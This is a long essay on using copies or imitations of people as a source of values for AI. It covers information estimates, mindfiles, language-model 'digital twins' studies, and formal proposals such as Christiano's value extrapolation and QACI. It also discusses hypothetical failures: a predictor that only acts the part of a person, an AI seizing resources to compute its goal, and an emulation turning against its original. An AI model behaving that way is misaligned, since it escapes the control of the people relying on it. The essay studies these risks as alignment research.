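A better reason to expect a lower total is that most differences in wiring may not matter to who somebody is. The two sides of a fly's brain differ in many of their weak connections, and most of those differences presumably have little effect on its behaviour. Counting wirings can't separate the differences that matter from the rest.

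Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by asking how information gets into a brain. At 10 bits a second, a person who learned day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. Adding the genome brings the total to less than 5 gigabytes, roughly one ten-thousandth of what the brain's synapses could store.

Zheng and Meister respond to the objection that people also learn unconsciously by pointing to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Normal surroundings contain lines at every angle across 180 degrees, while the kittens saw a range of only about 40, so they learned at most log₂(180/40), or about two bits. A large change in wiring can therefore reflect very little information, but other unconscious learning may involve more, as learning to play the violin probably does.

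Zheng and Meister's total also leaves out random events during development, which come from neither the genome nor the senses. These events are part of the reason identical twins differ, and nobody knows how many of them affect a person's character or judgement. A few would barely change the total, but if there are trillions, the total is far too low.

Landauer's number is probably too low as a measure of a whole person, because he tested only whether people recognised or recalled material they had studied. Merkle notes that he didn't measure what people learn by learning to ride a bicycle. He also didn't measure temperament or moral judgement, and two people with the same factual knowledge could differ in both.

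The evidence for redundancy is mixed. Recovery after losing half of the brain suggests that a person needs less brain tissue than most people have. But Zheng and Meister see little sign that brains keep spare copies of neurons. Many types of fly neuron exist in only two copies, one on each side of the brain, and a small stroke in a person's visual cortex can blind part of their field of view.

The comparison with artificial networks has a different weakness. Engineers who shrink a network usually have the trained original, so they can check that the small version behaves like it. People who have only a woman's letters can't make that check because they don't have her brain. Her brain might have a short description that nobody could work out from the outside.

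Describing what distinguishes one person from another therefore probably takes more information than Landauer's estimate and much less than Sandberg's. On these figures, a very thorough record might contain enough bits, but it is harder to determine whether it would contain the ones that distinguish that person.

### Repeated and missing information

Let P stand for everything about a woman that her copy has to get right, and R for the record. Information theory gives the uncertainty that remains after the builders have studied the record:

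H(P | R) = H(P) − I(P; R)

H(P) is the initial uncertainty about the person, and I(P; R) is how much the record reduces that uncertainty. I(P; R) can't exceed the size of the record, but it can be much smaller.

Repetition is one reason. Suppose she gives her preferred answer to a yes-or-no question 89% of the time, and the builders have no idea which answer that is. Her first reply gives them half a bit of information about her preference. Later replies add less and less, and the total can never exceed one bit, even if the record contains a thousand replies. Someone who sends similar messages to the same colleagues every day can fill a large archive without revealing much.

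Even a varied record can miss a trait entirely. Everyday emails are unlikely to reveal the change in moral judgement that frontal brain damage can cause. If a copy is meant to represent someone's values, their answers to a few hundred well-chosen moral dilemmas could be more useful than another decade of their emails.

Memories that nobody recorded are a more serious problem. Suppose a woman often thinks about a walk she took with her grandmother but never mentions it to anyone. No letter describes it, and her genome holds no trace of it because it was fixed before she was born. The builders could invent a walk that suited everything else they knew about her, but they couldn't tell whether it matched the one she remembered.

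Gwern doubts that such losses matter much, because an event someone can't easily recall is probably not very important to who they are. He adds that forgotten events leave traces. If childhood abuse left a man unable to form relationships, the absence of relationships in his record will show the part that matters. This is a fair point about forgotten events, but the woman remembers the walk perfectly well. Also, many different childhoods could leave a man single, and each might make him judge other people differently.

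Relatives can fill some of the gaps, but what they add may make the record more accurate than the person's own beliefs were. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, 2025) describes a house called Bailiwick where he lived as a child. His family imagined that it was named after James Bailey, the circus owner. According to an unpublished local history, the name came from Benoni Baley, who built the house in 1743. An emulation of a relative who died believing the circus story should believe it too, so the builders would need to know what each person believed as well as what was true.

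### One detailed brain and a small correction

Gwern's question suggests a way to use an incomplete record. Builders could map one human brain in great detail, then use much cruder data about other people to adapt the emulation to each of them. The emulation would already be able to see, speak and understand other people, so each person's record would only have to supply the differences between that person and the one whose brain was mapped.

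Conversation works similarly. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. "She's done it again" carries few bits, but a friend may know exactly who has done what. Likewise, a working human brain could learn much more from a diary entry than a computer with no prior knowledge could.

The correction would be hard to make. A detailed brain copied from an adult volunteer would contain that volunteer's memories and convictions. Averaging many people's synapses wouldn't remove them, because human brains don't match cell by cell. The builders would have to replace the volunteer's memories and convictions with another person's, and nobody knows which synapses to change to give a brain a particular belief, let alone the memories of a particular childhood.

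They could instead let the emulation learn about the woman as people ordinarily learn, by reading her diaries and practising her habits. It might eventually predict her opinions very well. But it would know her past only as a biographer does, and it would still remember being the volunteer. By the roadmap's definition, it would not be an individual emulation of the woman, because it would lack most of her memories and skills.

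Gwern also suggests using diaries to supplement a poorly preserved brain, which looks more promising. The damaged tissue would still supply most of the information about the person. A letter describing the person's wedding could help the builders choose between two possible repairs, even if it didn't contain the whole memory.

### What a genome adds

The 1.6 × 10⁸ bits that distinguish one genome from another would add 1.6% to the imaginary record of 10¹⁰ bits. They would add proportionally more to real records, nearly doubling the lifetime output of the woman who wrote 2,000 words a day.

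Much of a person's genome would be of no use to the builders, because many DNA differences have no known effect on the brain. Gwern makes a good case that a genome can reveal possibilities that never came about, such as a disease the person was prone to but never developed. This could matter for a copy that lives on after the original dies. But a genome holds no memories, so it can't fill the largest gap in a life record.

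### Storing a life for later

Some people are already collecting such records, hoping that future technology can use them. The best-known effort belongs to Terasem, a movement whose supporters believe technology could overcome death. Martine Rothblatt set up its free CyBeRev project and later LifeNaut, and developers merged the two in 2024. Users build a "mindfile" from diaries, photographs, videos and answers to Bainbridge's personality questionnaires.

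In the Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and Terasem official, estimates that twenty minutes a day for about five years will produce a strong mindfile. That is about 600 hours, and at 10 bits a second the user would contribute about 2.2 × 10⁷ bits, less than 2% of what Landauer thinks a person remembers. Old letters, social media posts and accounts by relatives would add more. Novoa sensibly prefers short clips of everyday moods and gestures to holiday footage. He acknowledges that nobody has built true "mindware", the software that would turn a mindfile into a conscious mind.

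Preserving the brain keeps far more information but costs more. Gwern puts personality and intelligence tests at no more than about $100 and brain preservation at $80,000 or more. Writing a diary for ten minutes a day over 60 years takes nearly 4,000 hours, which he values at over $29,000 even at the minimum wage.

Mindfiles also let people choose what to leave out. Novoa recognises that omitting painful or negative experiences could distort the reconstructed personality, while including them could expose sensitive details. People are unlikely to choose their omissions at random. If a man leaves out the times he lied to his wife or bullied a colleague, the record will make him seem kinder than he was, and a copy built from it would probably be kinder too. That might make the copy a better source of values for an AI, but those values would no longer be entirely his.

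## Training a model to imitate a person

A language model can already read a person's records and answer questions as that person might, though nobody has built the mindware that Novoa describes. In this approach, called learned imitation, a model predicts what somebody would say or do without copying their brain. It is the only kind of copy of an individual human that people can make today, and it is cheap. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of tests that supplied their data.

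### How a model learns to answer for someone

A company first trains a language model on an enormous amount of text by many people. The model learns language and general knowledge, and it learns to predict fairly well what people tend to think. The builders of a copy then adapt the model to one person. The simplest way is to put the person's records into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers, with an instruction to respond as that person would. The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new data and changes the model itself.

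*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares imitating a person to updating a belief. The model starts with a guess about how anyone would answer, and the person's records should move that guess towards how that individual would answer. If they move it too little, the copy answers much as the generic model would. Researchers call these copies "digital twins", though they resemble the person much less than an identical twin might. The experiments are mostly attempts to measure how far the records move the guess.

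### What a two-hour interview supplies

Park and colleagues ran the best-known experiment. An AI interviewer talked to each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on subjects such as race, and improvising follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each. They then completed a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and played games for real money. When a model predicted a survey answer, the researchers kept that answer out of its prompt. They also dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview.

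The first version of the study, in 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It became known for copies that predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own retests did, though always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. The 2026 revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which correctly predicts about four percentage points more of the survey answers. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the generic baseline (59.3%) and the test-retest ceiling (79.5%) each copy closes.

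| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 79% |

Two hours of talking therefore capture about half of what is individual in someone's survey answers, which is a lot for such a small record. The fine-tuned model had an unfair advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. That training would be impossible for a question people have never been asked.

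Most of the interview was unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the copies relied mainly on what people said and hardly at all on how they said it. The interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a copy can infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work, whereas the student knows this without having to infer it.

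The copies were also too consistent. When asked the same question twice, a copy built from an interview gave the same answer 96% of the time, while people did so about 80% of the time. Copies based on the older GPT-4o were closer to the human rate, at 79%, but they were less accurate. A copy's consistency seems to depend on which company's model it uses, when it should depend on the person being copied.

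### Moral and political answers

Models trained to imitate a person do worse on opinions than on facts. The baseline here is a model that knows a few demographic facts about the person, including their political leaning.

| Type of question | Demographic facts only | Interview | Interview and survey | Same person two weeks later | Distance covered by interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
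| Political attitudes and voting | 62% | 67% | 71% | 78% | 56% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 69% | 79% | 44% |
| Descriptions of oneself | 45% | 66% | 68% | 76% | 74% |
| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 80% | 81% | 85% | 80% |

Some questions are easier to guess than others, but the copies still do worst on moral attitudes after a correction for chance agreement. Their corrected scores are 52% on moral attitudes and about 75% on facts.

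The interview by itself does particularly badly on moral attitudes. It raises the score from 61% to 65%, only 22% of the distance to 79%. Answers to other survey questions alone raise it to 68%, almost as high as both sources together. A person's life story apparently reveals less about their moral opinions than their other opinions do, which is another reason to ask people about their values directly.

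The copies also make people's political views fit their ideology too closely. Across 92 questions on political and social issues, participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.26 with their own ideology. For copies made from both interviews and surveys, the figure was 0.38. A conservative woman who supports legal abortion might therefore get a copy that opposes it. Such unexpected opinions are much of what distinguishes her from other conservatives, and an AI that took its values from that copy would lose them.

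Participants' choices with real money were even harder to predict. In one game, players could keep their money or put some into a shared pot that benefited everyone. Participants put in 74% on average, and their copies put in 56%. Across five such games, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 for the copies with the most information, 0.27 for copies with only demographic facts, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, longer interviews won't help much, and builders will need records of what people do.

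### Testing copies on new subjects

Three of the study's authors went on to found Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, so tests by other groups are valuable. The largest public collection of data for this purpose comes from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 American adults 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else, which took an average of 2.42 hours per person including a retest. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses:

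accuracy = 1 − (difference between the two answers / range of the scale)

If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her copy answers 6, the copy is off by one sixth of the scale's range and scores 83%. By this measure, participants scored 81.7% when their answers were compared with their own earlier ones, and the copies scored about 72%. As Peng and colleagues point out, nobody had compared these copies with a model that knew only demographic facts.

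Peng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then made that comparison. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in total, on subjects such as luxury goods, hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. Each copy had its person's full set of earlier answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
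| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Using 500 of a person's answers raised accuracy to 74.8%, from 73.4% with no information about the person. The gain over using 14 demographic facts was a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. If the earlier retest figure of 81.7% is roughly the right ceiling for these new questions, the copies closed about 17% of the gap between the 73.4% baseline and that ceiling. Their answers were also closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they were supposed to represent.

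The correlation improved more than the accuracy did because it reflects how well the answers track differences between people, rather than how close each answer is. Suppose two women of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic model answers 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Fuller copies might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time but puts the women in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 still explains only 4% of the variation between people, about the same as the DNA score for extraversion. This comparison slightly understates how well the copies do, since a single answer is noisier than a score from a whole personality test.

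Results for values were mixed. Correlations were higher on questions about conflict, helping others and personality, but lower on politics and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. The copies were also less accurate for people with less education or income, and for people whose political views were far from the centre. Some errors were systematic, with copies more likely than their originals to say that people can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. These errors misrepresent the originals' values, even if some readers may prefer the copies' values.

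Park and colleagues probably got much better results partly because they used a newer model, though Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.23. The questions probably matter more. Park's copies could use a person's answers on abortion or police powers to predict other answers in the same survey, while Peng's had to predict opinions on new subjects from personality tests and reasoning puzzles. Park and colleagues repeated Peng's comparison with the generic model on their own questions and got the opposite result. Their fullest copies agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time. An imitation seems to capture what is distinctive about a person well on questions closely related to its records, but poorly on less related ones.

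A German study, Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), fits this explanation. They built copies of 500 people from a national household survey with more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They tested the copies on 183 other questions from the same survey, using the partial-credit measure. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times what Peng and colleagues found. But the survey covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one fact often implies another, so these results are weak evidence about moral judgement.

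Kinzinger and Hartmann also ranked the questions by how varied people's answers were and gave the models progressively more of the list. Most of the benefit came from the first three quarters. Together with the shortened interviews, this suggests that adding more of the same kind of record soon stops helping. This could mean that people are simple, as Gwern believes, or that long records are repetitive. The remaining gap on moral questions is a reason to favour the second explanation, at least for values.

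### Centaur, a model of people in general

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to model how people in general make choices. They collected more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and described each experiment in words. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices, using data from 90% of the participants for training and the rest for testing.

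Each model's score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. For psychological models, each designed for one kind of experiment, the figure was 57%. Centaur also predicted people's choices in some kinds of experiment that it had never been trained on, including one on moral decisions.

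These scores measure how much it helps to know how people choose in general, rather than to know a particular participant. Binz and colleagues wanted Centaur to reproduce the range of behaviour in a population. In one learning task, for instance, some people repeat whatever choice was just rewarded and others plan ahead. When Centaur played the task repeatedly, it used the first strategy in some runs, the second in others, and a mix in the rest. That makes it a good example of a generic model in the statistical sense. When Peng and colleagues started their individual copies from Centaur, they got worse results than with an ordinary GPT model, possibly because the Llama model Centaur is built on was weaker.

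Nature published the work on Centaur in July 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, and critics objected to the word "cognition". Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that nobody can judge a fine-tuned model's performance without carefully examining its training data. Both objections seem right if the aim is to understand the mind, but they matter less if the aim is only to predict what most people would choose in a familiar kind of situation.

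According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, a follow-up by Centaur's developers found that the extra training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it less like people, across several families of models. Telling a chatbot to play a given person did not improve its predictions of that person's choices in these experiments. This is worrying for copies of individuals, because most of them use models that have had this extra training.

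### Sideloading and Guardian Angels

Some people want a copy for its own sake. "Sideloading", an approach associated with Alexey Turchin, attempts a rough upload of a person by giving a language model a very large prompt about them. One of its developers, commenting on a post by the AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth, reports surprisingly good results for the resources involved, hopes the method will help with AI alignment, and has published a personal mindfile for anyone to experiment with. Such reports are hard to evaluate without a baseline, because friends who are impressed by a sideload may be noticing how much any good language model would get right.

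Gwern (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, doubts that prompts are enough. He has published a great deal, yet he finds that recent chatbots imitate him badly. GPT-3 seemed to him to understand him better in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026. This is one writer's impression, but it agrees with the finding about assistant training. He also argues that a prompt mostly helps a model find what it has already learned, so prompting works badly for people who are unlike anyone in the training data.

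A guardian angel would be a model that keeps training on one person's emails, conversations and corrections. Mixing in some general text would stop it from forgetting how to do other things. Several slightly different versions could answer each question, and if they disagreed, the system would ask the person and train on the reply. Gwern expects these questions to fall to a few hard ones a day. The model would do the person's work and screen their messages for scams, at a cost of more than $1,000 a month. Gwern has founded a company to build it, but it is still only a plan.

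Asking the person questions is the most promising part of this approach. Gwern thinks differences in personality and moral values may amount to only kilobits of information, which a few thousand well-chosen questions could collect. He had a language model invent questions about his essays and interviews, guess several possible replies to each, and ask him the most interesting question. He found that his answers included things he would never otherwise have written down. Researchers could use the same method to look for moral opinions that interviews miss.

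Gwern, who writes that "you are what your brain does", defines a person by their values, preferences and personality, and leaves out autobiographical memories. So even a perfect guardian angel would not be an individual emulation by the roadmap's definition. Whether memories matter for values is less clear. For example, a man might forgive a thief because he remembers his own brother stealing food. A copy that learned he is lenient, but didn't know about his brother, could also forgive a rich embezzler whom the man would have condemned.

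### Does predicting a person produce that person?

Training rewards accurate prediction, and the model that best predicts a person might be quite unlike that person. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an alien actress playing a human. To be convincing, she has to work out what a human would do, which may take more intelligence than being human. An observer can learn little from the performance about her own mind or about what she will do when it ends.

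In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth (2025) explains why training could favour an actress over a copy. Suppose a program could run a perfect copy of the woman. A single run would produce one thing she might say, but training usually requires the probability of what she did say, given everything she had done before. The program would have to run the copy from many possible states of mind and keep only the runs that matched her past. If she had made 20 earlier choices, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, about one run in a million (2²⁰) would match. That is too much computation for any learner, so training tends to find a method of prediction that needs less, and this method need not resemble her thinking.

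Wyeth accepts the argument but sees a way around it. If what the learner knows fully determined a person's next action, predicting that action would be no harder than running the copy once. He therefore proposes giving the learner signals from the person's brain as well as information about their circumstances. At first this makes the task too easy, because the learner may be able to read the decision directly from the signals. The training therefore supplies older and older signals, so that the learner has to work out what happened between the signals and the action.

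In the roadmap's notation, the rule f updates the state of the brain and the rule g turns that state into an action. With fresh signals, the learner needs only g. With signals that are k steps old, it also has to apply f, with the right inputs, k times before applying g:

x(t) → x(t+1) → … → x(t+k),  O(t+k) = g(x(t+k))

Ageing the signals makes the learner more likely to learn f, which is what distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. But the learner might still find a shortcut from the old state to the new action.

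This approach has serious practical problems. No instrument records more than a tiny part of a living human brain in detail, so the signals would leave much of the person's state unknown. Brains are also probably chaotic, so the older the signals are, the less they determine what the person does next. Wyeth's solution requires actions to be nearly determined, but his training procedure gradually removes that condition. He thinks the biggest obstacle is the outside world. A learner with ten-second-old signals must not have to guess whether the phone has rung since then, so it would need a record of everything relevant that the person saw and heard.

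Wyeth also insists on starting with an untrained network, so that a failed copy is unlikely to be much cleverer than its original. He warned the sideloading developer that fine-tuning a large language model probably won't produce a copy that behaves properly in new situations, and that prompting is worse. But an untrained network contains no information about people in general, so it would have to learn language and common sense, as well as the person's opinions, from one person's data. This is far more demanding than anything Park or Peng tried. One reader doubted that anyone could make a network reliable in unfamiliar situations, since machine learning has long struggled with this. Wyeth replied that such reliability is improving quickly in practice and that theorists are beginning to understand it. He hopes his procedure would produce copies loyal to their originals, but nobody has tried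 it.

### Learning from many brains

Researchers could also use brain data to train a model that doesn't imitate any one person, which Gwern calls "brain imitation learning". Long before anyone scans a complete human brain, researchers will have scanned small pieces of brain and recorded brain activity from many people. An artificial network could train on these data until its activity and connections resembled those of human brains, just as language models train on text by many writers. Gwern expects such networks to arrive years or decades before the first emulation of an individual. They would resemble human minds in many ways, but they wouldn't offer the reassurance that people hope to get from copying someone they trust.

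One reader replied that the brain's layout might not help a network of artificial neurons, because evolution adapted that layout to biological neurons, which behave differently. The reader conceded that imitating patterns of activity without copying the layout might avoid this problem.

Centaur provides a little evidence that the two kinds of network can converge. Binz and colleagues used its internal activity to predict the brain scans of 94 people doing a task, and it predicted them better than the original Llama's activity did, although Centaur had trained only on choices. But the scans measure whole regions, so they can't show whether the networks work alike in detail. Stanford's Digital Brain Project should provide a much better test of what a model can learn from brain data.

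For copying one person, brain imaging looks like an expensive way to learn what a questionnaire could measure. Gwern notes that researchers may need to scan hundreds of thousands of people or more before they can predict the Big Five traits from brain activity as well as a paper test measures them. He thinks brain signals might eventually reveal things that people know but can't put into words, which would be very useful if moral judgement is partly knowledge of that kind.

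### When an imitation is good enough for values

Every copy in the experiments above is a simulation, like the diary-trained model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, because its training doesn't require it to reach the person's answers the way the person does. For some purposes this doesn't matter. If an AI needs to know whether a woman would want her hospital to share her records, and she has answered fifty similar questions, a simulation will probably be good enough, and she can check its answers.

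It matters much more for indirect normativity, where somebody has to think about new questions, perhaps for a very long time, and possibly change their mind. A copy must then respond to new circumstances as the person would, and the evidence that it can is discouraging. Park and colleagues ran five experiments on their participants and the copies, each changing one feature of a situation, such as whether a harmful act seemed intentional. The copies usually responded in the right direction but far too strongly. When they were given both the interview and the survey answers, the typical effect was 4.9 times as large as in people. An exaggeration that large might be harmless in one judgement, but in a long chain of reasoning each judgement would build on the ones before it.

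Errors don't always build up quickly. Centaur behaved realistically in three experiments when Binz and colleagues fed its own choices back into it. But those were short laboratory tasks with a known range of human behaviour to compare against. Nobody has a record of what a person concludes after a thousand years of reflection, so nobody can train a model on it or check the result. There would be more reason to trust an emulation here, because the process that produced the person's past opinions would also produce the new ones. The best an imitation can do is stop and ask the person, as a guardian angel would, and that works only while the person is alive and knows the answer.

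## Taking values from one emulated person

In 2012, Christiano defined a goal for an AI by imagining one person who had the best computer imaginable and could think for as long as they liked. The AI would have to estimate what that person would conclude, but nobody would have to build an emulation of them, just as a programmer can often predict what a program will print without running it. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary for LessWrong, Christiano admitted that nobody would want to run an AI with these values as they stood. He wanted a definition precise enough for people to raise exact objections, and readers soon raised many.

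### How the definition works

1. Researchers record a large amount of data from a volunteer, including images of the volunteer's brain.
2. The definition names a mathematical object, H, as the model that best explains the data. Finding H would take a search through every possible model, which no real computer could finish, but a definition can refer to the result of a search that nobody carries out.
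3. The definition connects H to T, an imaginary computer with unlimited power. Christiano notes that a formal description of the programming language Python, running with unlimited memory, would be enough to specify T.
4. H works with T for as long as necessary and then outputs a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the plan, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate.

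People often describe the output as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a score. In Christiano's version it is probably just one number, and it isn't obvious how an AI could affect it. The explanation is that H can use T to simulate worlds like ours, find the AI in them, and base the number on what the AI does. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to drain a marsh to build a power station. It can't run H and T, but it might estimate that H would choose 0.3 if AIs like it drain the marsh and 0.8 if they leave it alone. It then picks the action a with the highest expected score,

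E[U | an AI like this one does a]

and leaves the marsh alone.

One commenter worried that the AI might also use this connection to get H to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Another replied that H should pay no attention to the AI at first. The people in the box would then have to keep the AI out, which reverses the usual problem of keeping a dangerous AI in a box. Christiano added that they would let it in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. The scheme is therefore safe only if H can tell when they have reached that point.

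### When the best explanation is not a person

Definitions of this kind usually treat the simplest explanation as the best. If the shortest program for a model is L bits long, the model gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight. This rule could select something other than the volunteer.

One candidate is the recording equipment. A file of brain images depends on the scanner as well as the brain, so a model that explains the file has to reproduce the scanner's blurring and noise too. If used to continue the file, the model would predict more images rather than the volunteer's opinions. The images also don't show the synapses, so many different brains would fit the data, and the rule would select the one that is simplest to describe.

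Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already considered a larger candidate, the whole universe. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, a program that simulates all of it may be shorter than a program for one brain. Suppose, using invented figures, that the laws and starting conditions take 10,000 bits and pointing to the recording takes another 1,000. The total of 11,000 bits is far less than the 1.4 billion that Landauer estimated for a person's learned memories alone. The shortest program would then contain the volunteer along with everybody else, so the definition would not isolate a person whom anyone could connect to T.

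A third candidate is a program describing a civilisation that has enormous computing power and runs simulated copies of the recording session. This program would also fit the data, but the civilisation would decide what the simulated volunteer does next. If its members knew that an AI would take its goals from the result, they could make the volunteer answer however they liked. The search includes such programs, however far-fetched they sound, because it covers every possible program. Nobody knows whether any of them would be short enough for the search to select it.

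More data would help with the gaps in the images but would do little about the other two problems, because a correct model of the universe or a careful simulator would match any amount of data perfectly.

### Asking a different question

A later proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), starts from a whole world and locates a person's work within it. Someone receives a question in a file, works on the question for a fixed period, perhaps a week, and saves an answer in another file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained a different question, such as what an AI should aim at.

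The hard part is defining "the first file" in mathematics that describes only a universe. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function called a carver, which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. The carver also provides a way to find the corresponding data in other worlds and replace it with different data. A second carving finds the answer. This would return garbage in the great majority of worlds, but the hope is that it works often enough for the real answers to stand out.

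That hope is reasonable if the garbage is random. Suppose the carving works in 1% of cases, after weighting, and returns a random large file in the rest. Two random files almost never match, so the most common answer would be the real one. But failures need not be random. If 5% of them returned a file full of zeros, that file would be the most common answer instead. Leake and Persson worked out the scheme in more mathematical detail in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, but nobody can run the calculation to find out which kind of failure dominates.

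QACI places fewer demands on the person than Christiano's definition does. They keep their body, their desk and their colleagues, and they work for a week instead of centuries. If the question needs more time, their answer can describe a further question for another run, and each run can begin with the same well-rested person. Only their notes change between runs, which limits how far they can drift. The drawback is that the person in each run can learn only as much as one person can in a week, from notes they have to take on trust.

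Both schemes start with a living person who agreed to take part, rather than trying to rebuild somebody from a genome and a life record. If builders used Christiano's search on such a record, they would get the simplest person consistent with it, with every gap filled by whatever took the fewest bits to describe.

### Work for people who do not exist

Mitchell Porter, a regular commenter on LessWrong, thought the approach was a way of avoiding the problem. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he compared it to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon to work on it. Neither emulations nor the computers to run them exist. He wanted living people to work out human values by ordinary research, and thought a team of uploads made sense only as an emergency measure, if time was very short and computing power was plentiful.

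The main reply was that even an AI on weak hardware can reason about the likely output of a program it could never run. This answers Porter's complaint about hardware, but it leaves the AI with the hard work of predicting where centuries of moral thinking would lead. A later comment on *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* similarly argues that plans to have uploads do the hard work and plans such as QACI, which have a superintelligent modeller do it, both aim for a method simple enough to set up once. Ordinary training, by contrast, keeps people involved throughout.

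Christiano argued that an AI could make useful predictions about H even before it was very capable. People can already tell that H would object to torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people do could tell too. One commenter offered a counterexample that replaces the brain images in H's definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the images but practically impossible to turn back into them, and adds a search for the images. The new definition specifies the same H, and people can still tell that H would object to torture, but an AI that had only the definition could learn nothing about H from it.

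Christiano replied that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, if necessary by asking them. The commenter wondered what it could ask, since nobody knew how to define "torture" for a machine. That objection was strong in 2012 but is much weaker now that language models can discuss torture. These models predict people in general better than they predict one individual, so an AI could probably avoid obvious atrocities long before it knew what H in particular would want.

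Several commenters feared that an AI with a goal this hard to calculate would seize every available resource to calculate it, and might destroy the world before learning that H disapproved. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a later essay by Christiano, offers a partial answer. He suggests defining the value of each action as how good he would judge it after idealised reflection. An AI unsure of his verdict would have to weigh the chance that he would condemn the action, so it should avoid anything he would probably hate. The reflection would need to be only as wise as the AI, because consequences the AI can't foresee can't affect its choice. This works only if the AI's early guesses about him are roughly right, because otherwise its uncertainty won't make it careful about the right things.

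### Centuries with a perfect computer

Even an accurate H might not stay sane. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Nobody can simply remove boredom and resentment from a brain. Entertainment might distract the emulated person or change his values, and if the simulation ended when he answered, he might think mainly about his death.

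Christiano answered that T would let H build a very pleasant place to work and a community to share it. The companions could be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people found in simulations of worlds like Earth. But the commenters saw trouble with this too:

- Early choices about the surroundings would influence later ones, so small differences at the start could lead to very different values.
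- H might begin by creating an attractive companion and end up pursuing pleasure and putting off the question for ever.
- Organising a productive society, while also preventing one's own values from drifting, may be too hard for one person.
- Simulating Earth's history would recreate its suffering, which no decent person would want to do.

The last point is awkward because it means the scheme would work better for a callous person than for a kind one. Christiano himself raised the further problem that H would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter.

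Some of these risks grow with time. Suppose that in each decade H has a 2% chance of abandoning an important commitment for a bad reason. Over 500 years, the chance of this happening at least once is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

The 2% figure is made up, and a community might catch some of the mistakes. But forbidding change wouldn't fix the problem, because the purpose of the exercise is to let H's views change for good reasons. An outside observer who disliked H's conclusion after 500 years would struggle to tell whether H had become wiser or just drifted.

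### Would an emulation care about its original?

Wyeth is more hopeful about emulations that actually run. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he makes a weak and a strong claim about whether an emulation would share its original's aims. The weak claim is that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original, so if it became all-powerful, it would protect her and certainly wouldn't take her apart for her atoms. The strong claim is that near-perfect alignment is possible. In the strongest version of this claim, the emulation would act on the wishes the original had before the upload and give no special weight to its own welfare.

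Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one roughly holds for some people but not all. His evidence is mostly introspection: he thinks he would feel attached to his original if he were an emulation, and he wouldn't exploit an emulation of himself. He accepts that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original, and that almost any emulation would do so under torture.

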